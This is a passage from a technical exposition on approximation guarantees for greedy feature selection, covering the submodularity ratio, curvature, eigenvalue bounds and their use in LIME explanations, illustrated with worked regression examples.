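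Stochastic greedy also keeps a guarantee when the objective is only weakly submodular. Khanna and colleagues prove that its average score is at least (1 − e^(−γ) − ε) · f(O), where ε is the tolerance that sets the sample size. With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee is 23% of the best score, compared with 33% for standard greedy.

The oblivious rule, which keeps the k features with the best individual scores, has a much weaker guarantee of γ/k. Its set always includes the best single feature, and by the third step of the proof, this feature alone scores at least γ/k times f(O). With γ = 0.4 and k = 5, the guarantee is 8% of f(O).

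### Picking more than k features

The proof doesn't depend on stopping after k picks. If greedy selection makes r picks, the gap shrinks r times, and Elenberg and colleagues obtain

f(G_r) ≥ (1 − e^(−γr/k)) · f(O),

where O is still the best set of size k. The user accepts a longer explanation in return for a score closer to that of the best short one. With γ = 0.4, doubling the number of picks raises the guarantee from 33% to 55%.

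A 90% guarantee requires the remaining gap e^(−γr/k) to be at most 0.1, so r must be at least k · ln(10)/γ, or about 2.3k/γ. For γ = 0.4, this is about 5.8k. For the flower photograph, with k = 5, that is 29 of the 30 patches, too many to serve as an explanation. For a 200-word text with k = 10, it is 58 words. Even with a submodular objective, the guarantee requires about 2.3k picks, which is 12 patches or 24 words.

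In this formula, γ also depends on r because U is now the larger set G_r. The minimum covers more choices of L, so it can only fall or stay the same. Elenberg and colleagues warn that the guarantee therefore doesn't necessarily approach 100% as r grows. Someone who bounds γ for sets of five features can't reuse that bound for sets of 29.

The same formula gives a guarantee for the smallest-set problem. If some set of k features reaches the target δ, greedy selection reaches at least (1 − ε)δ after k · ln(1/ε)/γ picks, rounded up. This only guarantees getting close to the target, but coverage functions allow a stronger conclusion because they count whole items. If k words cover all m emails, then after k · ln(m) picks, rounded up, fewer than one email remains uncovered, so all of them are covered. For the 12 blocked emails, where k = 2, the bound is 2 · ln(12), which rounds up to five words,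 though greedy selection needs only three.

### When the explanation must follow other rules

The third step assumes that greedy selection can add any feature it hasn't picked. This is true if the only constraint is a limit of k features. But a bank might want at most one feature from each of several groups, such as one measure of income and one of debt. An early pick can then rule out a feature in the best set.

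For submodular objectives, greedy selection still guarantees at least half the best score under such a rule. But for every γ below 1, Feldman and Ward construct objectives where greedy selection's share of the best score shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. Their example has two features, v and o, of which the explanation can include only one. On its own, v scores twice as much as any other feature, so greedy selection takes it first. This rules out o, which would have made all the remaining features more valuable. With o in the set, the total contribution of those features grows without limit as their number grows, while without o it stays below a fixed bound.

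*When Weak Submodularity Meets Matroids* (2026) calculates how quickly the guarantee weakens as the explanation grows. When one feature is chosen from each of ten groups and γ = 0.4, the paper's lower bound is about 4% of the best score. If the only constraint were a limit of ten features, the guarantee would be 34%.

### Why no general method has a better guarantee

A more elaborate search can beat greedy selection on particular inputs, as beam search did in the credit-rating example. It can also have a better guarantee, but the amount of computation rises quickly. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, studied methods that try every set of q features as a starting point, complete each one greedily and keep the best result. For a fixed k, the number of computations grows as n^(q+1). For a monotone submodular objective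 and k = 5, their formula gives the following guarantees.

| Features in each starting set (q) | Growth of computation | Guaranteed share of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain greedy) | n | 67% |
| 1 | n² | 75% |
| 2 | n³ | 82% |
| 3 | n⁴ | 90% |
| 4 | n⁵ | 100% |

With 30 patches, starting from each single patch takes about 3,300 evaluations instead of 140, which is practical if the network runs quickly. But the benefit shrinks as k grows. For k = 20, starting from every single feature raises the guarantee only from 64% to 66%. Nemhauser and Wolsey proved that no algorithm whose computation grows at the same rate has a better guarantee than the corresponding method in this family. For large k, the guarantee of any method whose computation grows as a fixed power of n is therefore limited to about 1 − 1/e.

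Their result concerns algorithms that learn about f only by evaluating it on sets, as a practitioner does with a black-box model. Feige (1998), in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover*, proved a limit for coverage functions that applies even to algorithms given a full description of the objective, such as a list of which words appear in which emails. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a share of the best coverage that exceeds 1 − 1/e by any fixed amount. Feige also proved, under a somewhat stronger assumption, that the logarithmic factor in the smallest-set guarantee for coverage is essentially the best possible.

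Harshaw and colleagues extended the limit to γ below 1, proving that no polynomial-time algorithm that only evaluates f can improve on the guarantee of 1 − e^(−γ) by any fixed amount. In their construction, a randomly chosen set T of k features scores 1. The objective agrees with a decoy objective on every set except fairly small ones that overlap unusually heavily with T. Under the decoy, no set of k features scores much more than 1 − e^(−γ).

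An algorithm that isn't given T has only a tiny chance of evaluating a set that overlaps with T enough to reveal the difference from the decoy. With polynomially many evaluations, it almost certainly gets the same values it would get from the decoy, so it returns a set that scores at most about 1 − e^(−γ), while T scores 1.

For every positive γ, Bian and colleagues also construct objectives on which greedy selection achieves exactly 1 − (1 − γ/k)^k of the best score, so a sharper proof can't improve the greedy guarantee either. These objectives are artificial, and the limits apply only when γ is all we know about f. A stronger guarantee requires more information about the objective, such as a higher lower bound on γ or a limit on how quickly gains diminish.

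## The ratio worked out on an example and compared with other measures

With only three columns, a regression example lets us compute the R² of every set of columns by hand and see how far the guarantee lies below the actual result. Suppose a bank's model scores applicants by how much their salary exceeds the usual pay in their region and by how reliably they repaid earlier loans. An analyst wants the two columns that best reproduce the scores, measured by R². The repayment record has a correlation of 0.54 with the score, salary 0.5, and the region's average salary 0. Salary and the regional average have a correlation of 0.8, because highly paid applicants tend to live in highly paid regions. The repayment record is uncorrelated with both.

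Let b₁ and b₂ be the correlations of two columns with the target, and r their correlation with each other. The R² formula then becomes

R² = (b₁² − 2r·b₁·b₂ + b₂²) / (1 − r²).

Salary and the regional average together reach 0.25 / 0.36 ≈ 0.694. The repayment record adds 0.54² ≈ 0.292 to any set, because it is uncorrelated with the other columns.

| Columns in S | R² |
|---|---|
| Salary | 0.250 |
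| Regional average | 0 |
| Repayment record | 0.292 |
| Salary, regional average | 0.694 |
| Salary, repayment record | 0.542 |
| Regional average, repayment record | 0.292 |
| All three | 0.986 |

With k = 2, greedy selection picks the repayment record first. Adding salary would then raise the score by 0.25, while adding the regional average would not raise it, so greedy selection picks salary and ends with a score of 0.542. The best pair, salary and the regional average, scores 0.694, so greedy selection reaches 78% of the best score.

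For any part L of the greedy set and any group S of up to two columns outside L, divide the sum of the individual gains from adding each column in S to L by the joint gain from adding them all. The ratio γ is the smallest of these fractions. For L = ∅ and S = {salary, regional average}, the individual gains are 0.25 and 0 and the joint gain is 0.694, so the fraction is 0.36. The same S also gives 0.36 for L = {repayment record}, and every other choice gives 1. So γ = 0.36, and greedy search is guaranteed at least 1 − e^(−0.36), or 30%, of the best score. The slightly stronger formula for k = 2 gives 33%.

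### Suppressors

The regional average is useless alone but adds 0.444 once salary is in the set. The regression's weights show why. Its best prediction from the two columns is

1.39 × (salary − 0.8 × regional average).

The bracket is the part of an applicant's salary that the region doesn't predict. Subtracting the regional part removes 64% of the variance in salary but doesn't change salary's covariance with the score, because the regional average is uncorrelated with the score. The remainder therefore predicts the score much better than salary alone does.

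Statisticians call a column like the regional average a *suppressor variable*, because it suppresses irrelevant variation in another column. Johnson, Stine and Foster (2016), in *Submodularity in Statistics*, describe suppression as fundamentally the same problem as Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes or reverses once the analysis accounts for another variable. They call the problem Simpson's paradox when the columns are categories and suppression when they are numbers.

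For two columns with a positive correlation r, the formula above shows when suppression occurs. The pair scores more than the sum of its single scores whenever

r > 2b₁b₂ / (b₁² + b₂²).

If both columns are equally correlated with the target, the right side is 1 and there is no suppression. If one is uncorrelated with the target, the right side is 0 and any overlap between the columns causes suppression. If b₁ and b₂ have opposite signs, the right side is negative, so suppression is certain. These cases matter for judging simulated tests of selection methods because, as Johnson and colleagues point out, such tests often give every relevant feature the same weight, which favours the methods.

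Suppression can also involve many columns. In another of their examples, all but one of p columns contain large random errors, and the last column contains the same errors with the opposite sign. The target is the sum of the columns, in which the errors cancel. Any p − 1 columns have an R² near 0, while all p together have an R² of 1.

### What γ depends on

γ depends on how the columns correlate with the target as well as with each other. Suppose the target, the model's score, had a correlation of 0.5 with both salary and the regional average, with everything else unchanged. The two columns would be largely redundant, with a joint R² of 0.28, and γ would be 1. If those correlations were 0.25 and −0.25 instead, γ would be 0.2. The value 0.36 therefore applies only to this combination of objective, table and target. In LIME, the target is the network's output for one label, so explaining a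 second label can change γ even though the greyed photographs stay the same.

The submodularity ratio γ also depends on the scale of the objective. Bian and colleagues study an objective that is the determinant of a matrix, which is supermodular although its logarithm is submodular. Taking the logarithm doesn't change which of two sets scores higher, so both objectives have the same best set and lead to the same greedy picks. Yet γ is 1 for the logarithm and can be far lower for the determinant. They note that the guarantee for the logarithm doesn't carry over to the determinant. Similarly, replacing the query objective p(x_S) with its logarithm can change γ without changing any of the picks.

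### Variants of the definition

In the salary example, γ is 0.36 whether L ranges over all sets, over the subsets of the greedy set, or only over the sets that greedy selection passes through. These three versions of γ do not all agree in a slightly changed version of the earlier credit-rating example, where salary and savings determine the score and the rating is a noisy copy of it. If the rating's correlation with the score is 0.7 instead of 0.8, its R² is 0.49, just below the 0.5 that salary and savings each have. Greedy selection then skips the rating and picks salary and savings, which together predict the score perfectly.

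If L must be a subset of the greedy set, γ is 1 and the guarantee is 63%. If L can be any set, it can be {rating}, a case the search never encountered. Salary and savings then add 0.17 each but 0.51 together, so γ drops to 0.68 and the guarantee to 49%.

The proof needs even fewer comparisons, because each round uses only the current greedy set and the features of the best set O that are still missing from it. Khanna and colleagues define the ratio for a single such pair of sets before taking the minimum. In the original credit-rating example, with a correlation of 0.8, this ratio is 1 in the first round and 0.53 in the second. Using each value in its own round gives a guarantee of 63%, compared with 46% if 0.53 applies to both rounds. But calculating these values requires knowing O, which would make the guarantee unnecessary.

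Definitions can also differ in the sizes they allow for S. If S can have up to k features, γ can't rise as k grows. But Das and Kempe report ratios that didn't fall steadily with k in their experiments, probably because they computed only groups of exactly k features. In the salary example, using only such groups would raise the ratio from 0.36 for k = 2 to 0.55 for k = 3, where the only group contains all three columns.

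A pruned version of the ratio ignores any group of features that would add at most 20% to the current score. If the features of O that the greedy set lacks form such a group, the greedy set already has at least 1/1.2, or 83%, of the best score, so lacking them can't cause a large shortfall. On two real datasets, pruning raised the ratio to about 0.8 or more, from below 0.4 in most cases. A ratio of 0.8 guarantees about 55% of the best score, compared with 33% for a ratio of 0.4.

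### Small ratios with good results

Those two datasets covered Boston house prices, with 15 features, and life expectancy in 65 countries, with 29 indicators. Das and Kempe selected two to eight features and found the true optimum by exhaustive search. Forward selection was always optimal or close to it, even though the unpruned ratios were low. Two datasets are weak evidence about regressions in general, but they show that forward selection can be nearly optimal when γ is low.

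Two features can also predict the target exactly together when each is almost useless alone. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a four-row table from Miller (2002) in which the target is the difference between two columns. Both columns contain values near 1,000 or −1,000 and differ by at most 2, so each is almost uncorrelated with the target. A third column has a correlation of 0.45 with the target, so greedy selection picks it first. Adding any one other column then barely improves the fit. With k = 2, greedy selection reaches an R² of 0.2, while the best pair reaches 1.

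The next table compares the guarantee with the actual result in all the regressions so far.

| Columns available | k | γ | Guarantee, 1 − e^(−γ) | Greedy's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, job years, debt | 2 | 0.80 | 55% | 100% |
| Salary, savings, credit rating (correlation 0.8) | 2 | 0.53 | 41% | 74% |
| Salary, regional average, repayment record | 2 | 0.36 | 30% | 78% |
| Miller's table | 2 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% | 20% |
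| Miller's table | 3 | 0.000002 | 0.0002% | 100% |

A lower γ doesn't imply a worse result. Greedy selection does better in the salary example, despite its lower γ, than in the credit-rating example. In Miller's table, one more pick raises the result from 20% to 100% without changing γ, because greedy selection has then chosen all three columns.

A user who stops when the gains look negligible would never make that third pick. If γ is known to be reasonably high, it limits how much the user can miss by stopping. When no remaining feature adds more than g, any two of them together add at most 2g/γ. For γ = 0.8 that is 2.5g, but for Miller's table the limit is too large to rule anything out.

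### Curvature

γ limits how much gains can grow as the set does. *Generalized curvature*, written α, limits how much they can shrink. Bian and colleagues define it as the smallest number for which

gain of i when added to B ≥ (1 − α) × gain of i when added to A

holds for all sets A and B, with A inside B, and every feature i outside B. If α = 0, gains never shrink and the objective is supermodular. If α = 1, a feature's gain can vanish, as it does when the set already contains a copy of that feature.

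For monotone objectives with f(∅) = 0, they prove that

f(G_k) ≥ (1/α)(1 − e^(−αγ)) · f(O).

With α = 1, the guarantee is the familiar 1 − e^(−γ). As α approaches 0, it rises to γ. For a submodular objective, the guarantee is 79% at α = 0.5, compared with 63% at α = 1. If γ = 0, the guarantee is zero for every α.

The improvement comes from the first step of the earlier proof, which assumes only that the greedy set and O together score at least as much as O alone. When α is below 1, the greedy picks still add part of their gains when combined with O, so the combined set scores more than O alone. In the salary example no gain shrinks, so α = 0. After greedy selection picks the repayment record, the best pair would still add its full 0.694, although its score is only 0.403 higher than the record's. Each of the two picks therefore gains at least 0.36 × 0.694 / 2 = 0.125. Together they gain at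 least 0.25, which is 36% of the best score rather than 30%.

No better bound is possible from α and γ alone. For every α between 0 and 1 and every positive γ, Bian and colleagues construct an objective on which greedy selection gets exactly the share of the best score that their finite-k formula guarantees. With α = 0, γ = 0.36 and k = 2, the construction has two decoys that add 0.5 each and two valuable features that add 0.5 each alone but 2.78 together. The decoys tie with the valuable features in both rounds, and if greedy selection picks the decoys, it scores 1, or 36% of the best score. The salary example has the same α, γ and k, but greedy selection reaches 78% there.

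Curvature improves the bound less when features are redundant. In the credit-rating example, the rating adds nothing once salary and savings are in the set, so α = 1 and the bound is no better than without curvature. Computing α exactly also requires a search over many sets. Bian and colleagues calculated α and γ in their experiments only for the sets along the greedy path, because an exhaustive search for the full versions took too long.

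### Pairwise measures

Johnson and colleagues propose a stricter measure that compares a feature's gain with and without one other feature. Their γ_s2 is the largest number for which

gain of i when added to A ≥ γ_s2 × gain of i when added to A ∪ {j}

holds for every set A and every pair of features i and j outside it. The purpose is to carry over what two-feature regressions reveal, such as the condition for suppression above, to larger problems. The submodularity ratio doesn't allow this because its definition changes with k.

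The drawback of γ_s2 is that it depends on the worst single feature, while γ depends on a sum. In the salary example, the regional average adds 0 alone and 0.444 after salary, so γ_s2 = 0. But γ is still 0.36, because salary has a substantial gain of its own. Johnson and colleagues observe that, in a two-feature regression, the two features can't both reach the worst value.

The guarantee from a good pairwise value can also weaken as groups get larger. If γ_s2 = 0.8, each additional feature can multiply another's gain by up to 1/0.8. In a group of five, the last feature added follows four others, so the pairwise value only guarantees that γ is at least 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

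### Closeness to a submodular objective

All the measures so far compare gains. Horel and Singer (2024), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, compare scores instead. They call an objective F *ε-approximately submodular* if there is a submodular objective f such that

(1 − ε) · f(S) ≤ F(S) ≤ (1 + ε) · f(S) for every set S.

Their results assume that f is also monotone and zero for the empty set. The definition suits an objective that is submodular but that the user can only measure with some error. For greedy selection they prove that

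F(G_k) ≥ [1 − ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^(2k) · (1 − 1/k)^k] / [1 + 4kε/(1 − ε)²] · F(O).

The table shows the guarantee for two explanation sizes.

| Error ε | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 46% |
| 0.05 | 42% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 9% |

The tolerable error shrinks in proportion to 1/k. If ε = δ/k for a small constant δ, the guarantee is at least 1 − 1/e − 16δ for every k ≥ 2. If ε shrinks more slowly, as 1/k^(1−β) for some positive β, then on some objectives greedy selection's share of the optimal value falls towards zero as k grows.

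Their example of such a failure has 1/(2ε) strong features worth 2 each, many good ones worth 1 each, and many that are almost worthless. The true objective adds up these values. The measured objective leaves out the value of the first good feature added to the strong ones, so greedy selection fills the remaining places with worthless features. With ε = 0.1 and k = 20, it scores about 10, while the best set scores 25. As printed, the error affects only the set of all strong features plus one good one, so greedy selection would start choosing good features after a single worthless pick. The argument works if the error also applies when the set contains worthless features.

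In this corrected example γ is 0, because two good features add nothing individually but 2 together. So a small ε doesn't ensure a positive γ. The salary example shows that a positive γ doesn't ensure a small ε either. The regional average scores 0 alone, so any submodular f within a finite factor must also give it 0, and f can't score the pair higher than salary alone. To approximate both salary's score of 0.25 and the pair's 0.694, f needs ε = 0.47, for which Horel and Singer's formula guarantees only 7%.

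For larger errors, no practical algorithm can guarantee a constant fraction of the best score. If ε is at least n^(−1/2+β), with β between 0 and 1/2, any algorithm that makes fewer than exponentially many evaluations gets at most 2/n^(β/2) of the best score on some objective. This cap falls slowly as n grows. With 1,000 features and β = 0.4, it is 50%, for errors of about 0.5 and a construction with k = 251. The result has little bearing on choosing five patches from 30.

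For large errors, the oblivious rule is an alternative to greedy selection if the underlying f is submodular and has low curvature c. It guarantees (1 − c) · ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))² of the best score. With c = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 33% for every k, while greedy selection guarantees 9% at k = 20.

These thresholds matter when the fill draws missing values at random, because each score is then an estimate. If the label stays the same in 80 of 100 draws, the standard error is four percentage points, or 5% of the score. Even if the exact objective is submodular, errors of 5% reduce the guarantee for k = 5 from 67% to 42%, and some of the 140 evaluations will have larger errors. This is a worst case, but Horel and Singer cite earlier work that recovers the best possible guarantee when the errors are independent and random. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the score takes 2,500 draws per set.

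## Surrogate models whose ratio can be bounded

For linear regression, the correlations among the features give a lower bound on the submodularity ratio γ. The bound doesn't depend on the target, so one calculation covers every output the regression might reproduce.

### A bound from the correlations among the features

As before, b_S lists the correlations between the features in S and the target, and C_S is the matrix of correlations among those features. Suppose greedy selection hasn't picked any features yet, so L is empty. Each feature's individual gain is its squared correlation with the target, and these gains add up to b_Sᵀ b_S. The gain from adding all of S at once is b_Sᵀ C_S⁻¹ b_S.

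How far the joint gain can exceed this sum depends on the *smallest eigenvalue* of C_S, written λ_min(C_S). It is the smallest variance that a weighted sum of the columns in S can have when the squares of the weights add up to 1. Inserting C_S⁻¹ into the product b_Sᵀ b_S can enlarge it by a factor of at most 1/λ_min(C_S). Therefore

joint gain ≤ (sum of individual gains) / λ_min(C_S),

and the fraction in the definition of γ is at least λ_min(C_S).

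If L already contains features, only the part of each new column that L doesn't explain can raise the score. Das and Kempe replace each column in S with this unexplained part, rescale it to variance 1 and apply the same argument. They prove that the smallest eigenvalue of the new columns is never below that of L and S together. The reason is that any weighted sum of the new columns is also a weighted sum of the original columns in L and S, and the squares of its weights add up to at least as much. Since L and S contain at most k features each,

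γ ≥ λ_min(C, 2k),

where λ_min(C, 2k) is the smallest eigenvalue of any block of 2k columns, or of the whole table if it has fewer than 2k.

A small eigenvalue means that one column is nearly a weighted sum of the others. Two columns with a positive correlation r have the eigenvalues 1 − r and 1 + r. For salary and the region's average salary, where r = 0.8, the smaller is 0.2. Whether a small eigenvalue harms greedy selection depends on the target. In the earlier variations on this example, γ was exactly 0.2 when the target followed the difference between the two columns, and 1 when it followed their sum.

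The earlier examples with bank tables all have λ_min = 0.2, which guarantees that greedy selection reaches at least 18% of the best score. It reached at least 74% in each of them.

Elenberg and colleagues construct a regression for which the eigenvalue bound is much less pessimistic. Column 1 is uncorrelated with the target, column 2 has a correlation of 0.1 with it, and column 3 has a correlation of 0.2. Columns 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.995 and together predict the target perfectly. With k = 2, greedy selection picks columns 3 and 2, for an R² of 0.049. Since λ_min is 0.0048, the bound guarantees 0.5% of the best possible R², and greedy selection reaches 4.9%. As the example becomes more extreme, greedy selection's share remains about ten times λ_min. So when λ_min is small, no guarantee based on it alone can be more than about ten times better.

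Exact duplicate features make the bound useless but don't harm the search. If a table lists both monthly and annual salary, λ_min is zero. But the second column adds nothing once the first is selected, so deleting it changes neither the best score nor greedy selection's score. The guarantee for the table without the duplicate therefore also holds for the original.

### Calculating the bound

Computing λ_min(C, k) is itself NP-hard, as Das and Kempe note. For five patches out of 30, calculating it exactly by enumeration requires examining every block of ten columns, about 30 million blocks. That is over 200 times the number of five-patch sets that an exhaustive search would score.

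The usual workaround is to compute the smallest eigenvalue for the whole table, λ_min(C), which takes a fraction of a second for 30 columns and is never larger than λ_min(C, 2k). It can be much smaller, though. If the table has more columns than rows, λ_min(C) is zero even when the smallest eigenvalue for every set of 2k columns is well above zero. Das and Kempe describe a better estimate for tables with only a few small eigenvalues, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of small eigenvalues.

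λ_min(C, 2k) can also be bounded without computing eigenvalues. If no two columns have a correlation above μ in absolute value, it is at least 1 − (2k − 1)μ. For k = 5, this bound is 0.55 when μ = 0.05, but it is zero or negative, and so uninformative, once μ reaches 1/9. According to Das and Kempe, most earlier analyses of greedy regression relied on μ in this way and failed when correlations were much larger than 1/k.

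### Guarantees for other selection rules

Orthogonal matching pursuit doesn't always pick the feature with the largest gain. Das and Kempe bound the shortfall using the identity given earlier, that a feature's squared covariance with the residual equals its gain times its unexplained variance. The unexplained variance lies between λ = λ_min(C, 2k) and 1, so the chosen feature has at least λ times the largest available gain. This gives a guarantee of 1 − e^(−γλ).

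Elenberg and colleagues improve this to 1 − e^(−λ) by skipping the comparison with the largest gain. The chosen feature's gain is at least its squared covariance with the residual, which is at least the average squared covariance of the features in the best set that haven't been chosen yet. The joint gain of those remaining features is at most the sum of their squared covariances divided by λ, so the proof needs only one factor of λ. With λ = 0.2, the guarantee rises from 4% to 18% if λ is the only known lower bound on γ.

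The individual scores of the k features that the oblivious rule keeps add up to at least as much as those of the best set. Redundancy can reduce the joint score of the chosen features to as little as the sum of their individual scores divided by λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of any block of k columns. For example, λ_max = k when the block is k copies of one column. Suppression can raise the joint score of the best set to as much as the sum of its individual scores divided by λ_min, the smallest eigenvalue of any such block. The guarantee is therefore λ_min / λ_max.

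For datasets with thousands of columns, Khanna and colleagues analyse a distributed version of greedy selection. It splits the columns at random among several machines, runs greedy selection on each, runs it again on all the columns they picked, and returns the best of these sets. The table compares this method's guaranteed average score with the guarantees for the other rules, assuming the same extreme eigenvalues for blocks of k and 2k columns.

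| Rule | Guaranteed share of the best R² | λ_min = 0.2, λ_max = 1.8 | λ_min = 0.9, λ_max = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward selection | 1 − e^(−λ_min) | 18% | 59% |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | 1 − e^(−λ_min) | 18% | 59% |
| Oblivious | λ_min / λ_max | 11% | 82% |
| Distributed greedy | half the product of the oblivious and forward guarantees | 1% | 24% |

When features are nearly uncorrelated, the oblivious rule, which is the simplest, has the best guarantee. If they are completely uncorrelated, R² is the sum of the features' individual scores, so both the oblivious rule and forward selection find the best set. The formula for forward selection still guarantees only 63% of the best possible R², because its proof allows for diminishing gains that don't occur in this case.

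### Das and Kempe's experiments

Das and Kempe computed these quantities for the house-price and life-expectancy data described earlier and for a synthetic dataset.

| Data | Features | λ_min(C) | γ | γ, ignoring groups that add at most 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 15 | close to 0 | mostly below 0.4 | 0.9 to 1.74 |
| Life expectancy (World Bank) | 29 | close to 0 | mostly below 0.4 | 0.8 to 1.40 |
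| Synthetic | 29 | about 0.11 | close to 1 | not reported |

Forward selection was also optimal or nearly optimal on the synthetic data. For the real data, the eigenvalue bound is even weaker than the 33% guaranteed by a γ of 0.4. Both real tables contain pairs of highly correlated columns, so even the smallest eigenvalue over pairs was low. On average, γ was almost five times as large as λ_min(C), evidently because the target wasn't strongly correlated with the near-cancelling combinations of columns.

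The last column of the table is closer to the observed results, but the values above 1 can't come from the full definition of γ, which never exceeds 1. It is safer to treat them as at most 1. Computing either version of γ also required searching many sets, so these estimates help explain why greedy selection worked but wouldn't have been a quick way to check beforehand whether it would.

Matching pursuit did slightly worse than forward selection, the Lasso somewhat worse, and the oblivious rule worst. Das and Kempe point out that the ranking of the greedy methods matches the strength of their guarantees. This is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because the later proof gives matching pursuit the same eigenvalue guarantee as forward selection. The life-expectancy data are also an easy test, because the adolescent birth rate alone predicts life expectancy so well that every method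 scored highly with two or three features.

The synthetic data also favour greedy selection. Das and Kempe drew 100 rows with correlations of 0.6 among the features and built the target with random weights between 0 and 10. If every pair of features has this correlation, the shared variation dominates and all 29 features have almost the same correlation with the target, to within about 5%. The condition for suppression in two-feature regressions shows that equally useful features with a positive correlation are redundant rather than complementary, so one would expect a ratio near 1 from this design.

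### Logistic regression and other likelihoods

A linear regression suits a model that outputs probabilities. If the user can see only a yes-or-no label, a logistic regression is more natural. It has no formula like R², but Elenberg and colleagues show that the eigenvalue bound has a counterpart for many other fitted models.

Let β be the list of weights and l(β) the log-likelihood, which measures how well those weights predict the labels. The score f(S) is the highest l(β) that uses only the features in S, minus the value with all weights at zero. From any β, the gradient ∇l(β) gives a straight-line forecast of l at another list of weights β′. The bound depends on how far the true value falls below this forecast:

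(m/2)‖β′ − β‖² ≤ l(β) + ∇l(β)·(β′ − β) − l(β′) ≤ (M/2)‖β′ − β‖².

Here ‖β′ − β‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The number m is the *restricted strong concavity* of l, the least it curves downwards, and M is its *restricted smoothness*, the most it curves downwards. "Restricted" means that the inequalities only have to hold for lists with few non-zero weights, here at most 2k.

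The result is γ ≥ m/M. Its proof compares the individual gains with the joint gain as follows.

1. Fit the model on L, and let g_i be the gradient entry for an unused feature i.
2. Change the weight of feature i by g_i/M. Because l curves by at most M, this alone raises the score by at least g_i²/(2M). Refitting can only improve on that, so the individual gains of the features in S add up to at least Σ g_i²/(2M).
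3. Now add all of S at once. Because l curves by at least m, no change of weights can raise the score by more than Σ g_i²/(2m).
4. Dividing the lower bound on the sum by the upper bound on the joint gain leaves m/M.

For linear regression with standardized columns, m is λ_min(C, 2k). M only has to cover changes to one weight at a time, so it is 1, which gives Das and Kempe's bound. Since m is never larger than M, the method can't prove that an objective is submodular, even when it is.

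Forward selection and matching pursuit are both guaranteed to reach at least 1 − e^(−m/M) of the best score. Elenberg and colleagues prove that the oblivious rule reaches at least (3/4)(m/M)² of it. This bound doesn't shrink as k grows if m/M stays the same.

In logistic regression, a sample with fitted probability p contributes to the curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If the columns are standardized and all fitted probabilities stay between 0.1 and 0.9, m is at least 0.09 · λ_min(C, 2k) and M is at most 0.25, so γ is at least 0.36 · λ_min(C, 2k). If the probabilities range from 0.01 to 0.99, the factor of 0.36 drops to 0.04. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the surrogate separates the labels well. If it separates them perfectly, the weights grow without limit and m falls to zero.

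A penalty on large weights prevents this. Subtracting (η/2)‖β‖² from the log-likelihood adds η to both m and M, which gives γ ≥ η/(η + 0.25) whatever the correlations among the features. But η has to be 0.25 for this bound to reach 0.5, and the bound is only 0.04 when η = 0.01. A strong penalty also changes the objective, so the guarantee applies to a fit with heavily shrunken weights. Elenberg and colleagues derive a bound that needs no penalty when the features are drawn at random from a well-behaved distribution. This bound requires enough samples, and its constants depend on the distribution, so a user can't readily turn it into a percentage.

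They also tested the methods on simulated labels that depended on 50 of 200 correlated features. Averaged over 20 runs, forward selection scored slightly better than matching pursuit, and both beat the Lasso and the oblivious rule. On a collection of news texts with 47,236 features, they left out forward selection because it was too slow, and matching pursuit reached the highest likelihood. They couldn't compute the optimum for searches this large, so the results rank the methods but don't measure how close any of them came to the best set.

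### LIME's selection step

LIME selects features from data that it generates itself, so the eigenvalue bound is far more useful here than it was for real tables. Each column records whether one patch is visible in each masked image. If the software hides each patch independently with probability 1/2, the columns are uncorrelated apart from chance. By a result from random matrix theory, the smallest eigenvalue of the whole table is near (1 − √(n/N))² for n independent columns and N samples. With 30 patches, this gives the following values.

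| Masked images | λ_min(C) | Guarantee for forward selection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.38 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.85 | 57% |

*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports defaults of 50 patches and 1,000 samples for LIME. With these settings, λ_min is about 0.60, which guarantees that greedy search reaches at least 45% of the optimal value.

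These values use the whole table, but for k = 5 only blocks of ten columns matter. With 1,000 samples, a typical block has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.81. The worst of the 30 million blocks has a smallest eigenvalue between 0.68 and 0.81, so the true eigenvalue guarantee is between 50% and 56%.

LIME also gives more weight to masked images that are closer to the original. The width of the weighting function is 0.25 by default, according to *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024). At this width, an image with half of its patches visible gets a weight of about 0.5, and the original gets 1. Most random masks hide close to half of the patches, so their weights are similar. The weighted sample is therefore equivalent to about 920 equally weighted images, and λ_min falls only from 0.68 to about 0.67. With a width of 0.1, the few images that show many patches dominate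 the fit. The sample is then equivalent to fewer than 300 equally weighted images, λ_min is roughly 0.5, and the guarantee drops to about 40%.

The weights could also create correlations between patches. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) points out that the sampling and the weights treat all patches alike, so every pair has the same expected correlation. For 30 patches and the default width, that correlation is about −0.003, which is too small to matter.

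Other ways of masking can create larger correlations. Suppose a sampler for text first draws the number of words to hide, with every number equally likely, and then chooses which ones. Any two words then have a correlation of 1/3, because both are likely to be visible when few words are hidden. The smallest eigenvalue can't exceed 2/3 however many samples the user takes. At 2/3, forward selection still has a guarantee of 49%, but the oblivious rule's guarantee falls to 17% for k = 10, where λ_max is 4.

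*What does LIME really see in images?* shows that, with independent masks and a wide weighting function, a patch's regression weight is proportional to the network's average output when that patch is visible minus its average output over all samples. Each patch's weight then depends on that patch alone, so ranking the patches by individual score, by regression weight or by forward selection should give much the same list, unless several patches are nearly tied.

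The guarantee for forward selection doesn't cover explanations built with the Lasso, such as those from the K-Lasso procedure that *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) describes. When Das and Kempe published their bounds, they knew of no comparable ones for the Lasso.

### Fit to the masked samples

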